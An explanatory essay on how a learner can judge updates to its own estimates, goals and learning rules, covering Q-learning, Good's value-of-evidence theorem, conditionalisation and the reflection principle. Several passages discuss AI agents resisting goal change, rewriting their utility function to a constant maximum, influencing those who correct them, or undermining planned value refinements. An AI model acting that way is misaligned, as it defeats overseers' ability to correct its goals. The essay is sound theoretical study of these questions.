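# Can a learner judge changes to its own value estimates?

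## What does a learner judge when it judges its own updates?

A learner is anything whose behaviour changes with experience, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Many learners choose what to do by keeping a numerical estimate of how good each option is, and they learn by revising these estimates, usually through a fixed process. But a person can think over a change of mind before adopting it, and some recent programs can inspect an edit to themselves and then keep or discard it. Such a learner needs a standard for judging whether the change is an improvement. Its only standard is its present estimates, goals and way of learning, and the change would replace some part of these.

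Several fields have run into this circularity. Epistemologists ask whether someone can use a method of forming beliefs to show that the same method is reliable. Decision theorists ask how people should decide whether to have an experience that will change their tastes. In computer science, the problem arises for programs that can rewrite their own code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with an imagined agent called Emmy, who is made of the same stuff as the world around her and can therefore alter herself. The problem is how Emmy can be sure that she makes only changes that help and doesn't damage her original goals. The answer depends a good deal on which part of the learner the change affects.

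### A diner in a new city

Someone who has just moved to a new city wants to eat well. Morishita and Suzuki (2026) call this case the "restaurant problem" in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*. The diner keeps a number from 0 to 10 for each restaurant, such as 7 for the grill and 6 for the noodle bar. Each number is a **value estimate**, the learner's current figure for how good an action or situation is, counting later consequences. One evening the diner tries the noodle bar, and their enjoyment of the meal is a 9. That enjoyment is a **reward**, a feedback signal that comes from outside the value estimates and is used to correct them.

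The simplest way to make the correction is a single line of arithmetic:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the diner got and what they expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap to close. With α at 0.2, one meal at 9 raises the noodle bar's estimate from 6 to 6.6, and a second raises it to 7.08, just above the grill's. Biologists use the same formula for animals. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* uses it to model how an individual revises its estimates of different feeding options.

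Value and reward can differ when actions have consequences beyond the meal. A café may serve a dull lunch but keep its weekend tables for regulars, so lunch there can have a low reward and a high value. To learn that, the diner has to credit the dull lunch with some of the reward from the good weekend. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from reward, does this by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the learner's own estimate, usually discounted, of the best that can follow.

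Many learning programs have one part that picks actions and another, the **critic**, that produces value estimates and uses them to grade those actions. Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why this split is useful. A learner may take the decisive action at time 12 and see no payoff until time 32, and it never sees what the actions it passed over would have led to. With a critic, an action counts as good if the estimate of the future rises after it and bad if the estimate falls. Training the critic is easier than training the part that picks actions, because the outcome shows which way a wrong forecast should have moved. Demski conjectures that learning to act generally requires some such predictive part, and this makes him uneasy because the learner then cannot justify its way of acting without relying on the predictions it started from.

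A belief is about how the world is, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grill's chef has left. A **utility function** is the standard by which an agent ranks outcomes, as opposed to its estimate of how well an action will meet that standard. Two diners may agree about every chef and every price and still disagree about where to eat, because one ranks evenings by taste alone and the other by taste minus the bill. The simple learner above has no explicit utility function. Its reward signal serves as the standard instead, which is one reason people easily confuse a change in what it estimates with a change in what it is trying to achieve.

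### Estimates, goals and ways of learning

Suppose a friend tells the diner that the noodle bar deserves an 8. The diner's current estimate of 6 makes the proposal look wrong, so the judgment is already somewhat circular. But the estimate can still be right or wrong, because it is about how much the diner would enjoy the noodle bar on average over many visits, and the estimate doesn't affect the cooking. More meals there will show who was right, but a diner who always eats at the place with the highest estimate never returns to the noodle bar, so its estimate stays at 6. Morishita and Suzuki describe this as the trade-off between exploiting a known favourite and exploring alternatives, and note that no single solution suits every environment.

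A proposal to change the goal is harder to check. Suppose the diner, who has so far ranked evenings by taste, considers ranking them by the welfare of the animals involved. Giving up the grill is a loss by the old standard but a gain by the new one. The diner could learn a great deal about the grill from another hundred meals, but nothing about which ranking to use. Facts can help when the goal is really an estimate of how to reach some further goal. For example, a diner who aims at cheap meals only in order to pay the rent can discover that they lead to doctor's bills. If there is no further goal, the change may be neither right nor wrong.

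In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want anyone killed, and his refusal seems plainly right. Yudkowsky claims more generally that many different utility functions preserve themselves in this way, so an agent with murderous goals would refuse a pill that made it peaceful. Both agents judge correctly by their current goals, so an agent's desire to keep its goal is no evidence about which goal it ought to have.

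Clean cases of a machine revising its own goal are rare. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) comes close. The study gave coding agents a set of stated values, let some agents edit those values at every iteration, and compared their programs with those of agents whose values stayed fixed. Over ten runs per variant, editing significantly lowered the final scores of agents that began with "openness", significantly raised those of agents that began with "conservation", and had no detectable effect on the rest. The comparison was possible because a benchmark scored the programs by a standard that edits to the values could not change. Because that standard was fixed, the values worked more like advice on how to reach a target than like the target itself.

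Finally, an update can change how the learner learns. The diner might raise α from 0.2 to 0.5, which seems harmless. Or the diner might decide that bad meals at a favourite restaurant are flukes and should not count. From then on the favourite's estimate can only rise, and the evidence that would expose the decision as a mistake no longer has any effect. A wrong estimate of the noodle bar makes the diner miss some good noodles, but a wrong way of learning distorts every later estimate, including any estimate of how well the new way of learning works. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the word "recursive" only for changes of this kind, where an update alters the process that forms and accepts updates, such as the code that computes reward or the programs that verify results.

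One successful update does not establish a lasting improvement in the learning process. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves this for agents that modify the software around a language model whose own parameters stay frozen. It compares two agents with the same model, the same tests and the same first modification, which passes validation and actually raises the expected reward. One agent can still improve further, while every later modification the other generates leaves its expected reward unchanged. No measurement at the first step can distinguish the two. The proof allows a modification to shape the agent's later behaviour in any way, so guarantees may still be possible for narrower classes of change.

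Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes a similar but more general distinction between the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that alter those rules, and the criterion that selects among alterations. He mainly argues that any definite judgement of a change holds some criterion fixed while the judgement is made. That criterion may itself be revised later, but something else must then be held fixed. Its replacement is validated either by the old criterion or by a different one, whose origin then has to be explained. Koch calls this the "evaluative lock", and he finds no uncontroversial example of a current artificial system that revises its own criterion from within.

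### Learners with a choice and learners without one

None of this affects a diner who simply follows the formula. A **proposed update** is a specific change to a learner's estimates, goals or way of learning that the learner has not yet applied, such as "move the noodle bar from 6 to 6.6". An **update rule** is a policy that specifies which update to make for each possible piece of evidence, such as "after every meal, close a fifth of the gap". A learner can consider a rule before it knows which way the evidence will point, but when it considers a proposed update, it usually already knows the direction of the change.

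*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that a learner that switches between update rules as evidence comes in may still be following a single procedure that depends on its history. For example, a diner who uses an α of 0.2 in ordinary months and 0.5 after a change of chef is following one rule that covers two cases. But according to the paper, switching can lead the learner into a range of possible models too large for it to choose among with the data it has.

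Ordinary Q-learning does not judge its updates. After each step, the algorithm computes a new value estimate and stores it, even if this lowers the estimate for the action it currently prefers. It never compares what would happen with the update to what would happen without it. The same is true of most neural network training. Koch concludes that when an outside trainer alters a model, the model is modified but does not modify itself. He adds that the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the training program counts as part of the system, then the larger system does modify itself. However, redrawing the boundary does not give the original model any new abilities.

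The circularity matters in practice only when accepting an update is one of the learner's actions, or when the learner's own critic grades the update. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists the algorithm that produces a self-modifying agent's updates separately from the "meta-decision layer" that governs which edits the agent accepts.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a working procedure of this type. The agent is a neural network that can edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each "night" begins with 128 practice tasks, after which the agent receives a full record of its performance. It can then read its weights, run computations on them, write an edit, and try things out within a limit of 20 rounds. When it asks for confirmation, the system runs the old and edited versions on 256 tasks hidden from the agent,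 under matching random conditions, and reports the differences. The agent then submits or withdraws the edit. Its opinion of the edit cannot influence the test results, but it interprets them with the weights it had at the start of the night, and it makes every decision with those same weights, including whether to submit the edit.

The central question is how well a learner can tell good changes to its estimates, goals or update rule from bad ones when it can judge them only by its current estimates, goals and update rule. One quick argument is that a learner able to accept or refuse such changes must refuse them all. Formal models of self-modification provide more careful answers about changes to goals.

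### Stability and bias

A property of an agent is **reflectively stable** if the agent would not choose to remove it when able to. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. Given the chance to build a successor, it builds another paperclip maximiser. He contrasts this with an agent that settles for any plan whose expected result clears some threshold. This agent will approve a successor that settles in the same way, but it may also approve one that always seeks the maximum, since a maximiser would clear the threshold too. Its willingness to settle is therefore not stable, even though the agent has no objection to it. Stability applies to particular properties, so a diner whose love of good food is stable can still welcome corrections to their estimates of every restaurant in the city. Stability also doesn't make a property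 good, since the paperclip maximiser's goal is stable.

**Self-endorsement bias** is a judge's tendency to favour changes that agree with it, whether or not it is right. People show a similar bias. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports experiments in which participants judged theories about invented creatures. As evidence against a theory mounted, participants held on to it longer if it was supposedly their own. The effect persisted when the comparison was a theory belonging to nobody in particular, which suggests that participants were favouring their own theory and not merely marking down a rival's.

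In machines, the nearest thing that researchers have measured is self-preference bias, the tendency of a language model acting as a judge to prefer its own answers to those of other models. It concerns finished answers and not proposed changes, but the difficulty in measuring it carries over. As *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) explains, a strong model that often votes for itself may be biased, or may simply have written the better answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two by bringing in an independent verdict on which answer was better:

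bias = (share of cases where the judge's answer was worse × how often it picked itself there) − (share where its answer was better × how often it failed to pick itself there)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 per cent of cases, and that it picks itself in 90 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the others. It wrongly picks itself in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of all cases and wrongly rejects itself in 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so its net bias is only 0.05. If it picked its better answers slightly less often, its net bias would be zero, but it would still pick itself in 40 per cent of the cases where its answer was worse. The paper therefore focuses on the rate of undeserved wins. For a learner that rejects most changes to its own estimates, the corresponding figure is how often it rejects changes that would have helped, which no one can compute from the learner's verdicts alone.

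## Why do current estimates seem to reject every change?

The obvious way to judge a change cautiously is the **current-estimate test**, in which a learner accepts a proposed update only if its existing estimates predict an improvement. A learner that applies this test will never change its behaviour.

Suppose the learner always takes the action with the highest value estimate. Write q(x) for its current estimate of action x, and max q for the highest of these numbers. Now someone proposes new estimates, q′, which would lead the learner to choose action a′. The current estimate of a′ is one of the numbers that max q is the maximum of, so

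q(a′) ≤ max q

Under the current estimates, the predicted gain is q(a′) − max q, which is at most zero. It is zero only when the update leaves the chosen action unchanged or switches to one that already tied for the highest estimate. The learner rejects these updates too, because a gain of zero is not an improvement.

The argument does not depend on q being accurate. A learner with random estimates would reject corrections just as firmly as one with accurate estimates. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski calls it fairly trivial that an idealised agent's behaviour is optimal by its own beliefs, because it chose that behaviour using those beliefs.

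Planning further ahead does not remove the difficulty. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2011) studies an agent that chooses, at every step, both an action and the policy it will follow next. He proves that the agent always keeps its present policy if it switches only when another policy scores strictly higher. A policy's score is an average over what the agent might observe next, so a rival policy could score higher only by doing better after at least one observation. The present policy already picks the highest-scoring action and successor after every observation, so no rival can do better after any of them.

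For example, a diner rates two restaurants by how likely each is to serve a good meal, and a friend proposes different ratings.

| Estimates | A, the grill | B, the noodle bar | Choice | Predicted effect of making the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.8 | 0.5 | A | −0.3 |
| Proposed | 0.4 | 0.6 | B | −0.2 |

Switching to the noodle bar loses 0.3 according to the current estimates, while staying with the grill loses 0.2 according to the proposed ones. Each choice looks better under the estimates that led to it, and nothing in the table can show which set is right. The estimates themselves determine the size of these losses, so the larger loss of 0.3 is no reason to prefer the current ones. If the friend had proposed 0 for the grill and 1 for the noodle bar, the predicted loss from staying would have been 1, but the friend would be no more likely to be right.

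### Letting the new estimates decide

If judging by the old estimates means rejecting every change, the diner might judge by the proposed estimates instead. The same inequality then applies in reverse. The proposed estimate of the old choice can never exceed the highest proposed estimate, so no update looks like a loss.

Comparing the highest estimate in each set works no better. An update that sets every estimate to 1 gets the top score, beating the current 0.8, but gives the diner no reason to prefer one restaurant to another. The same problem arises when an agent can change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent which scores the future by whatever utility function it will then have does best by rewriting that function to a constant maximum.

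A learner still has a reason to give some weight to its later standards. The essay *value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that must bring its owner a sandwich at home or at work. The drone gives equal weight to a utility function that favours home and one that favours work, and it can find out where the owner is for a small penalty. Under its current weighting, both destinations score the same whatever it finds out, so the information doesn't seem worth the penalty. It becomes worth the penalty if the drone scores each outcome by the utility function it will have afterwards. However, scoring outcomes this way also gives the drone a reason to influence the people who supply the changes to that function.

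According to *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the classical guarantees about learning assume that something, such as the tasks or the evaluator, is fixed and does not depend on the learner. Those guarantees do not cover agents that write their own evaluations, though such agents may still learn.

### What the argument assumes

The inequality always holds because it follows from the definition of a maximum. But it rules out every worthwhile update only if updates matter solely through the actions they lead to, the judge has no information beyond the estimates it is judging, and each estimate is a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

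An update can have effects other than through the learner's choices. A simpler set of estimates might lead to the same restaurant with less deliberation, and this saving can have value under the current estimates. Other people may also react to what the learner believes. Suppose a noodle-loving friend can tell whether the diner has sincerely changed their mind, and will reward the change with something worth 0.4. By the current estimates, adopting the friend's ratings is now worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which beats 0.8. The diner would accept the update for the reward, whether or not the friend's ratings are accurate. Hibbard's proof excludes such cases by assuming that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program.

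A learner that also values accuracy for its own sake has a stronger reason to reject changes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, uses measures of accuracy under which anyone with a given degree of belief expects that degree, and no other, to score best. Squared error is one such measure. Someone who gives a good meal a 50 per cent chance expects that moving to 55 per cent would add 0.0025 to their squared error. The first argument made that move merely pointless, since it changed no choice, but this one makes it slightly harmful.

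It matters more in practice that a judge often knows something the estimates leave out, such as who is proposing the change. *Local Trust*, an essay on when to let others decide, describes a weather forecaster called Alice. In its example, you think there is a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. You also know that Alice gives rain a 75 per cent chance a third of the time, and that it rains on 70 per cent of those occasions. One time in fifteen she is certain of rain, and she is always right. Otherwise she says 25 per cent or 0.

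Suppose a bet pays 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. If you estimate a 40 per cent chance of rain, you expect the bet to lose 0.2 on average, so you would decline and get nothing. If Alice decides for you, she bets whenever her estimate is 75 or 100 per cent, and you gain 0.2 on average. The inequality limits the value of any single fixed action, but Alice's choice varies from day to day, and it mostly rains on the days she bets.

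After hearing Alice's estimate of 75 per cent, you should believe 70 per cent rather than copy her number. The difference matters if you are offered a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 2.5 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above about 71 per cent, so Alice would take it and you should refuse. Similarly, a learner should treat a proposal from a good source as evidence and weigh it along with whatever else it knows.

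Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when you should prefer to base every decision on another person's opinions instead of your own. They show that you prefer this exactly when you expect the other person's estimates to be more accurate on every reasonable measure. In their analysis, your own opinions are fixed and known to you, but you are uncertain what the expert's are. That uncertainty makes a gain possible but does not guarantee one. In one of their examples, you consider two possibilities equally likely, and the supposed expert always gives 80 per cent to the false one. If you let this person bet for you, you would lose every time. The diner therefore needs some reason to think that the friend's ratings track the quality of the food.

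The learner may also have records of past outcomes to check a change against. Hibbard raises the worry that his proof would stop an agent from ever improving its model of the world. He answers that the agent has to look back and see which model fits its history, since it cannot assess a better predictive model by looking forward with the existing one. Suppose the diner has a log of twenty meals at each restaurant, with 9 good ones at the grill and 12 at the noodle bar. These rates of 0.45 and 0.6 are close to the proposed estimates, and the current estimate of 0.8 for the grill looks badly wrong. No forward-looking comparison between the two sets of estimates could have revealed this. The log helps less if the diner avoided the noodle bar because of the old estimates and recorded only two or three meals there.

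Fresh tests can also give a learner measurements that its existing weights could not supply. On one night, the weight-editing agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* completed more tasks in its own small tests after an edit, but the hidden tasks did not confirm the gain, and it withdrew the edit. Over four nights it kept one edit, which raised its completion rate on separate evaluation tasks from 41.6 to 45.2 per cent.

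Uncertainty gives a learner a reason to look for such information. The noodle bar's 0.5 may mean that a new chef is equally likely to be terrible, with a true value of 0.1, or excellent, with a true value of 0.9. If the diner can find out which, they will go to the grill if the chef is terrible and the noodle bar if the chef is excellent, for an average of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. Choosing now gives 0.8, so finding out is worthwhile if the effort reduces the value by less than 0.05. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) applies this reasoning to programs that must decide whether to keep computing. The value of stopping is the highest current estimate, and the value of computing for one more step is the expected value of the highest estimate afterwards, minus a penalty for the step.

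They also show that considering only one step at a time makes a program stop too early. Suppose the grill is known to please 70 per cent of the time, while the noodle bar's rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One good report raises the noodle bar's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single report cannot change the choice and appears worthless. Two good reports raise it to 3/4, and the chance of getting both is one in three, so the pair is worth about 0.017, not counting what it takes to get them. A learner that evaluates each small update separately can therefore miss a series of updates that together would change its choice.

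### Before and after the evidence arrives

In all these calculations, the learner judges an update rule before knowing what the evidence will be. The result changes if the diner waits until the evidence is in to judge the update. Suppose they adopt the rule "find out about the chef and set the estimate to match", and then hear that the chef is excellent. Under the rule, they should raise the noodle bar's estimate to 0.9. But if they first apply the current-estimate test to this update, the noodle bar is still at 0.5, so switching appears to lose 0.3 and they reject the update. If the news had been bad, lowering the estimate to 0.1 would not have changed their choice. Either way, the diner goes to the trouble of finding out but never gains the 0.05 that made it worthwhile.

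The same thing happens with probabilities. In an example of Pettigrew's, a meteorologist knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She gives Panama City 60 per cent, Pensacola 20, Mobile 15 and Biloxi 5. She is about to hear whether the hurricane struck Florida, where the first two towns are. Her rule is to drop the towns that the answer excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. If the answer is yes, she moves to 75 per cent for Panama City and 25 for Pensacola.

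With error measured as the sum of squared errors over the four towns, she initially expects an error of 0.575 if she never updates and 0.375 if she follows the rule. She then learns that the hurricane hit Florida. If she judges the new probabilities by her original ones, she expects an error of 0.625, which is worse than not updating. Her original probabilities still give a 20 per cent chance that the hurricane hit outside Florida, and the new ones give this no chance, so she expects a larger error from the new ones because they reflect what she has just learned. Once she judges by the new probabilities instead, she expects an error of 0.375 from them and 0.425 from the old ones.

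So a good rule can prescribe an update that the old estimates reject, and a general proof shows that learners can expect to gain from rules like the meteorologist's. But Pettigrew points out that the standard arguments for such rules apply to plans and dispositions. To conclude that someone must actually make the update, we need a further premise, such as that anyone who makes a rational plan must carry it out once the evidence is in. He has rejected that premise in earlier work.

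A learner with a fixed update rule, as in most current programs, needs no such premise because it never reconsiders. But a capable agent might try to interfere with a rule it cannot openly refuse. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard considers an agent designed to refine an approximate utility function as it learns. The agent might calculate that removing the refinements from its design would raise its score on the current approximation. *value learners and wireheading* suggests a milder version, in which a Go program that expects its later self to evaluate positions differently might choose a weaker move now to limit what that later self can do.

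## When can a learner expect to gain from an update?

The meteorologist expected her rule to reduce her error, as long as she judged it before hearing whether the hurricane had hit Florida. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind for decisions. If evidence is free, a person never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing than by choosing at once. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a neglected paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

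### Free evidence

The proof needs little more than the definition of a maximum. An agent must pick one of several actions, and can first find out which of several results is true. Write P(k) for the agent's probability of result k, and V(a, k) for the value it expects from action a if the result is k. The sign Σ means adding up over all the possible results. By choosing now, the agent can expect

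max over a of [ Σ P(k) × V(a, k) ]

By choosing after it knows the result, it can expect

Σ P(k) × [ max over a of V(a, k) ]

Let a* be the action that looks best now. It is still available after any result k, so the best action then is worth at least V(a*, k). Averaging over the results shows that the second quantity is at least as large as the first. It is strictly larger if some possible result would make another action better than a*.

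Take the diner again, with the noodle bar at 0.5 and the grill at 0.8. Suppose the grill's 0.8 is an average. With probability 0.75 its old chef is still there and a meal is worth 1.0, and otherwise a meal is worth 0.2. A phone call would settle the matter. If the chef has left, the diner will go to the noodle bar, so calling first is worth

0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

The gain of 0.075 comes entirely from the quarter of cases in which the diner avoids a bad meal.

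Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking does not change the thing looked at. He recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, has a subtler case. Suppose you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but you can first find out, with no effort, who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so it is sensible to decline.

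The agent must also expect to handle the evidence properly. In another of Skyrms's examples, the science-fiction villain Khan is about to put a worm in your brain that will make you believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. A diner with such a worm would go to the noodle bar when the chef is there and to the grill when the chef has gone, for an average of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.425, much worse than the 0.8 from not calling. The agent must also stop gathering information at some point, because if more free information were always available, a diner who always waited for it would never eat.

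### Choosing what to believe

Good compared looking with not looking. In 1976 P. M. Brown considered someone who will get the evidence anyway and has to choose an update rule. To **conditionalise** is to give each possibility the probability you previously gave it on the supposition that the evidence is true, as the meteorologist did. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) lays out Brown's reasoning. After each result, a learner who conditionalises chooses the action with the highest V(a, k). So by the learner's present expectations, no other rule does better than conditionalising, and in some decisions every other rule does worse.

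Brown values beliefs for the actions they lead to. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, treat the belief itself as the thing chosen and score it by its closeness to the truth. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalising is the only rule that maximises expected accuracy. Their proof works the same way as Brown's. For each possible piece of evidence, the conditionalised beliefs have the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the learner's present probabilities restricted to that evidence. The rule that always adopts those beliefs therefore has the highest expected accuracy when averaged over the evidence.

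Suppose the diner gives a new restaurant a 50 per cent chance of being good, and a food guide is right about new restaurants 80 per cent of the time, whether they are good or bad. The diner could ignore the guide (staying at 0.5), conditionalise (moving to 0.8 after a good review and 0.2 after a bad one), or trust the guide completely (moving to 1 or 0). If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, the error is the distance between the diner's probability and the truth. The table gives the diner's expected error and expected squared error for each option.

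| Response to the guide | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Conditionalise | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Jump to certainty | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Suppose a guide is right 80% of the time. A learner who conditionalises on its advice is off by 0.2 when the guide is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong, so the expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Conditionalising does better than jumping to certainty on squared error, but worse on absolute error. So which update rule is better depends on how the learner measures accuracy.

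The reason for the difference is easy to see. If you believe something to degree p but report x, your expected squared error is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when x = p. Your expected absolute error is

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = p + (1 − 2p)x

which, if p is above 0.5, keeps falling until x reaches 1. So squared error has the property that Pettigrew required of a measure of accuracy, that every set of probabilities expects itself to score best, and absolute error lacks it. Epistemologists call a measure with this property a **strictly proper scoring rule**.

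Schoenfield (2017) points out in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that Greaves and Wallace's main result does not assume a strictly proper measure. Without that assumption, the best rule is to conditionalise and then adopt whichever beliefs have the highest expected accuracy according to the conditionalised ones. Under absolute error, the second step moves the diner's belief from 0.8 to 1.

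Someone with a probability of 0.8 who wanted to minimize expected absolute error would become certain without learning anything, which is a good reason to dislike that measure. Under it, 0.8 could never be a stable response to a guide that is right 80 per cent of the time. A strictly proper measure avoids this because, by definition, each set of probabilities has a better expected score than any alternative when the expectation is calculated with those same probabilities. Epistemologists call a method that rates itself best in this way immodest. It is a further question whether immodesty is any evidence that the method works.

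These are also only expectations, and neither theorem guarantees an improvement for a learner that is wrong about the quality of its evidence. If the guide is right 40 per cent of the time but the diner conditionalises as though it were right 80 per cent of the time, the diner's average squared error will be 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.40, compared with 0.25 if the diner had ignored the guide.

Some philosophers have tried to do without the expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, a dominance argument holds that a state of belief is flawed because some alternative would do better however the world turns out. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) extends this approach to updating. These arguments don't use the learner's probabilities to weigh possible worlds against each other, but they still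 need a measure of accuracy.

The meteorologist also had a difficulty. Once she knew that the hurricane had hit Florida, updating looked worse than not updating by her original probabilities. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) proposes that she keep her original weights but apply them only to the possibilities that her evidence leaves open. That means 0.6 for Panama City and 0.2 for Pensacola, with Mobile and Biloxi left out. Her weighted error is then 0.30 if she updates and 0.34 if she doesn't, so updating is now better by her original weights. The paper revives an argument of this kind that its author had made with Hannes Leitgeb and later gave up.

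But leaving out Mobile and Biloxi is most of what conditionalising does, and someone who doubts that she should conditionalise might also doubt that she should leave them out. Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, argues more broadly that existing accuracy arguments assume norms about evidence that the pursuit of accuracy alone cannot justify. He suggests that learning changes how a person values accuracy, and that this change makes the new beliefs rational. If he is right, even an ordinary change of belief involves a change in the standard by which the learner judges it.

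### Which changes count as learning

So far the evidence has always been a definite statement such as "the chef has left", but many changes of belief don't come from such a statement. The diner may trust the grill less after glimpsing its kitchen, or after simply thinking about it. In such cases the learner can't list in advance what it might find out, but it may still have expectations about what its later opinions will be.

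In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a condition on such opinions, the **reflection principle**. On the supposition that your later probability for something will be r, your present probability for it should also be r:

P(q | my later probability for q is r) = r

The diner who plans to conditionalise on the guide trusts the probability they will have after reading it. If they end up at 0.8, the guide must have given a good review, and they already think that 80 per cent of restaurants with good reviews are good. Today's probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities the learner might have tomorrow, which here is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This means that a learner who expects to be more confident tomorrow, on average, should be more confident today.

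That averaging condition is weaker than the full principle. A diner who jumps to certainty also meets it, because their estimate is equally likely to end up at 1 or 0 and so averages 0.5. But before the update, they think that if their estimate ends up at 1, there is only an 80 per cent chance that the restaurant is good.

A bookmaker who knows no more than this diner can profit from the gap. Before the review appears, the bookmaker pays the diner 0.8 for a ticket that will pay 1 if the restaurant is good, with the sale cancelled if the review is bad. If the review is good, the diner becomes certain that the restaurant is good and pays 1 for an identical ticket. The two tickets cancel out, and the diner has lost 0.2. If the diner also bets 0.1 at even odds that the review will be good, the diner ends up 0.1 poorer whichever review appears. Skyrms describes the general result that, in simple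 cases with finitely many possible later opinions, a learner is safe from such schemes exactly when it satisfies the reflection principle.

He also shows that the principle is enough for Good's theorem to hold when the learner can't say what the evidence will be. The value of the best available action, plotted against the learner's probability, is a curve that never bends downwards, because it follows the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. The average of the curve's heights at several probabilities is therefore at least its height at their average. So if the learner's possible later probabilities average to its current one, and it trusts each of them in the way the principle demands, it expects to do at least as well by letting thinking or observation change its beliefs before it acts as by acting now.

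Huttegger has argued in the opposite direction, starting from the demand that a genuine learning experience should not foreseeably lead to worse decisions than the learner could already make. In *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (2014), he derives the reflection principle from that demand, and also from the aim of minimising expected inaccuracy. In *Superconditioning* (2024), he adds that a general form of the principle holds exactly when one can represent the change as conditionalising on something, even if nobody can say what.

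Skyrms concludes that deliberation counts as learning only if the learner's present estimate of each action's value equals the average of the estimates it might end up with. So a learner that meets this condition can't adopt a way of thinking that it expects to raise its estimates on average. The diner who dismisses bad meals at a favourite restaurant as flukes breaks the condition, because they expect their estimate of the restaurant to rise on average. They can discover this fault in advance, without knowing whether the restaurant is good.

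### Expecting to forget or go wrong

People sometimes expect their later opinions to be worse than their present ones. Suppose the diner had noodles tonight and is certain of it, but expects to have forgotten by next year. Since they eat noodles on three nights in ten, they will then assign a probability of 30 per cent to having had noodles on this night. The reflection principle appears to require them to lower their probability to 30 per cent now, which is absurd.

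Ulysses is the standard example. He knows that the rocks are dangerous, and he believes that the sirens' song will make him stop thinking so. Even supposing that he will come to see little danger, he now thinks the danger is great, and he is right. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that his critics mainly used stories like this one. Some also attacked the betting arguments, which he doesn't rely on to defend the principle in that paper. A bookmaker could make money from a man who is about to lose his judgement, but that doesn't show that anything is wrong with what the man believes beforehand.

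A better reply limits the principle to changes that the learner regards as learning. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's original principle this way, as being about learning or favourable changes in general. Skyrms likewise takes the principle's failure in Ulysses's case as a sign that Ulysses does not regard the Sirens' song as a source of information. Ulysses therefore sensibly makes sure that his later self can't steer, and the forgetful diner can write down what they ate.

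Used this way, the principle lets a learner sort proposed update rules, which is much better than rejecting them all. The learner supposes that a rule would lead it to a certain opinion, and asks whether it would hold that opinion now, given that supposition. The answer depends on its present beliefs about the rule, so if those are wrong, it can approve a bad rule. Ulysses would have satisfied the principle and still hit the rocks if he had never heard of the sirens and had taken their song for sound advice about navigation.

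### Evidence that is hard to pin down

Greaves and Wallace's theorem also assumes that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and that the learner is sure to learn the true one. Schoenfield argues that rational people often can't assume this. For example, when you turn on the radio, you might hear that it is raining in Singapore, or you might hear only static. It could be raining there even if you hear static, so "it is raining" can be true without your learning it.

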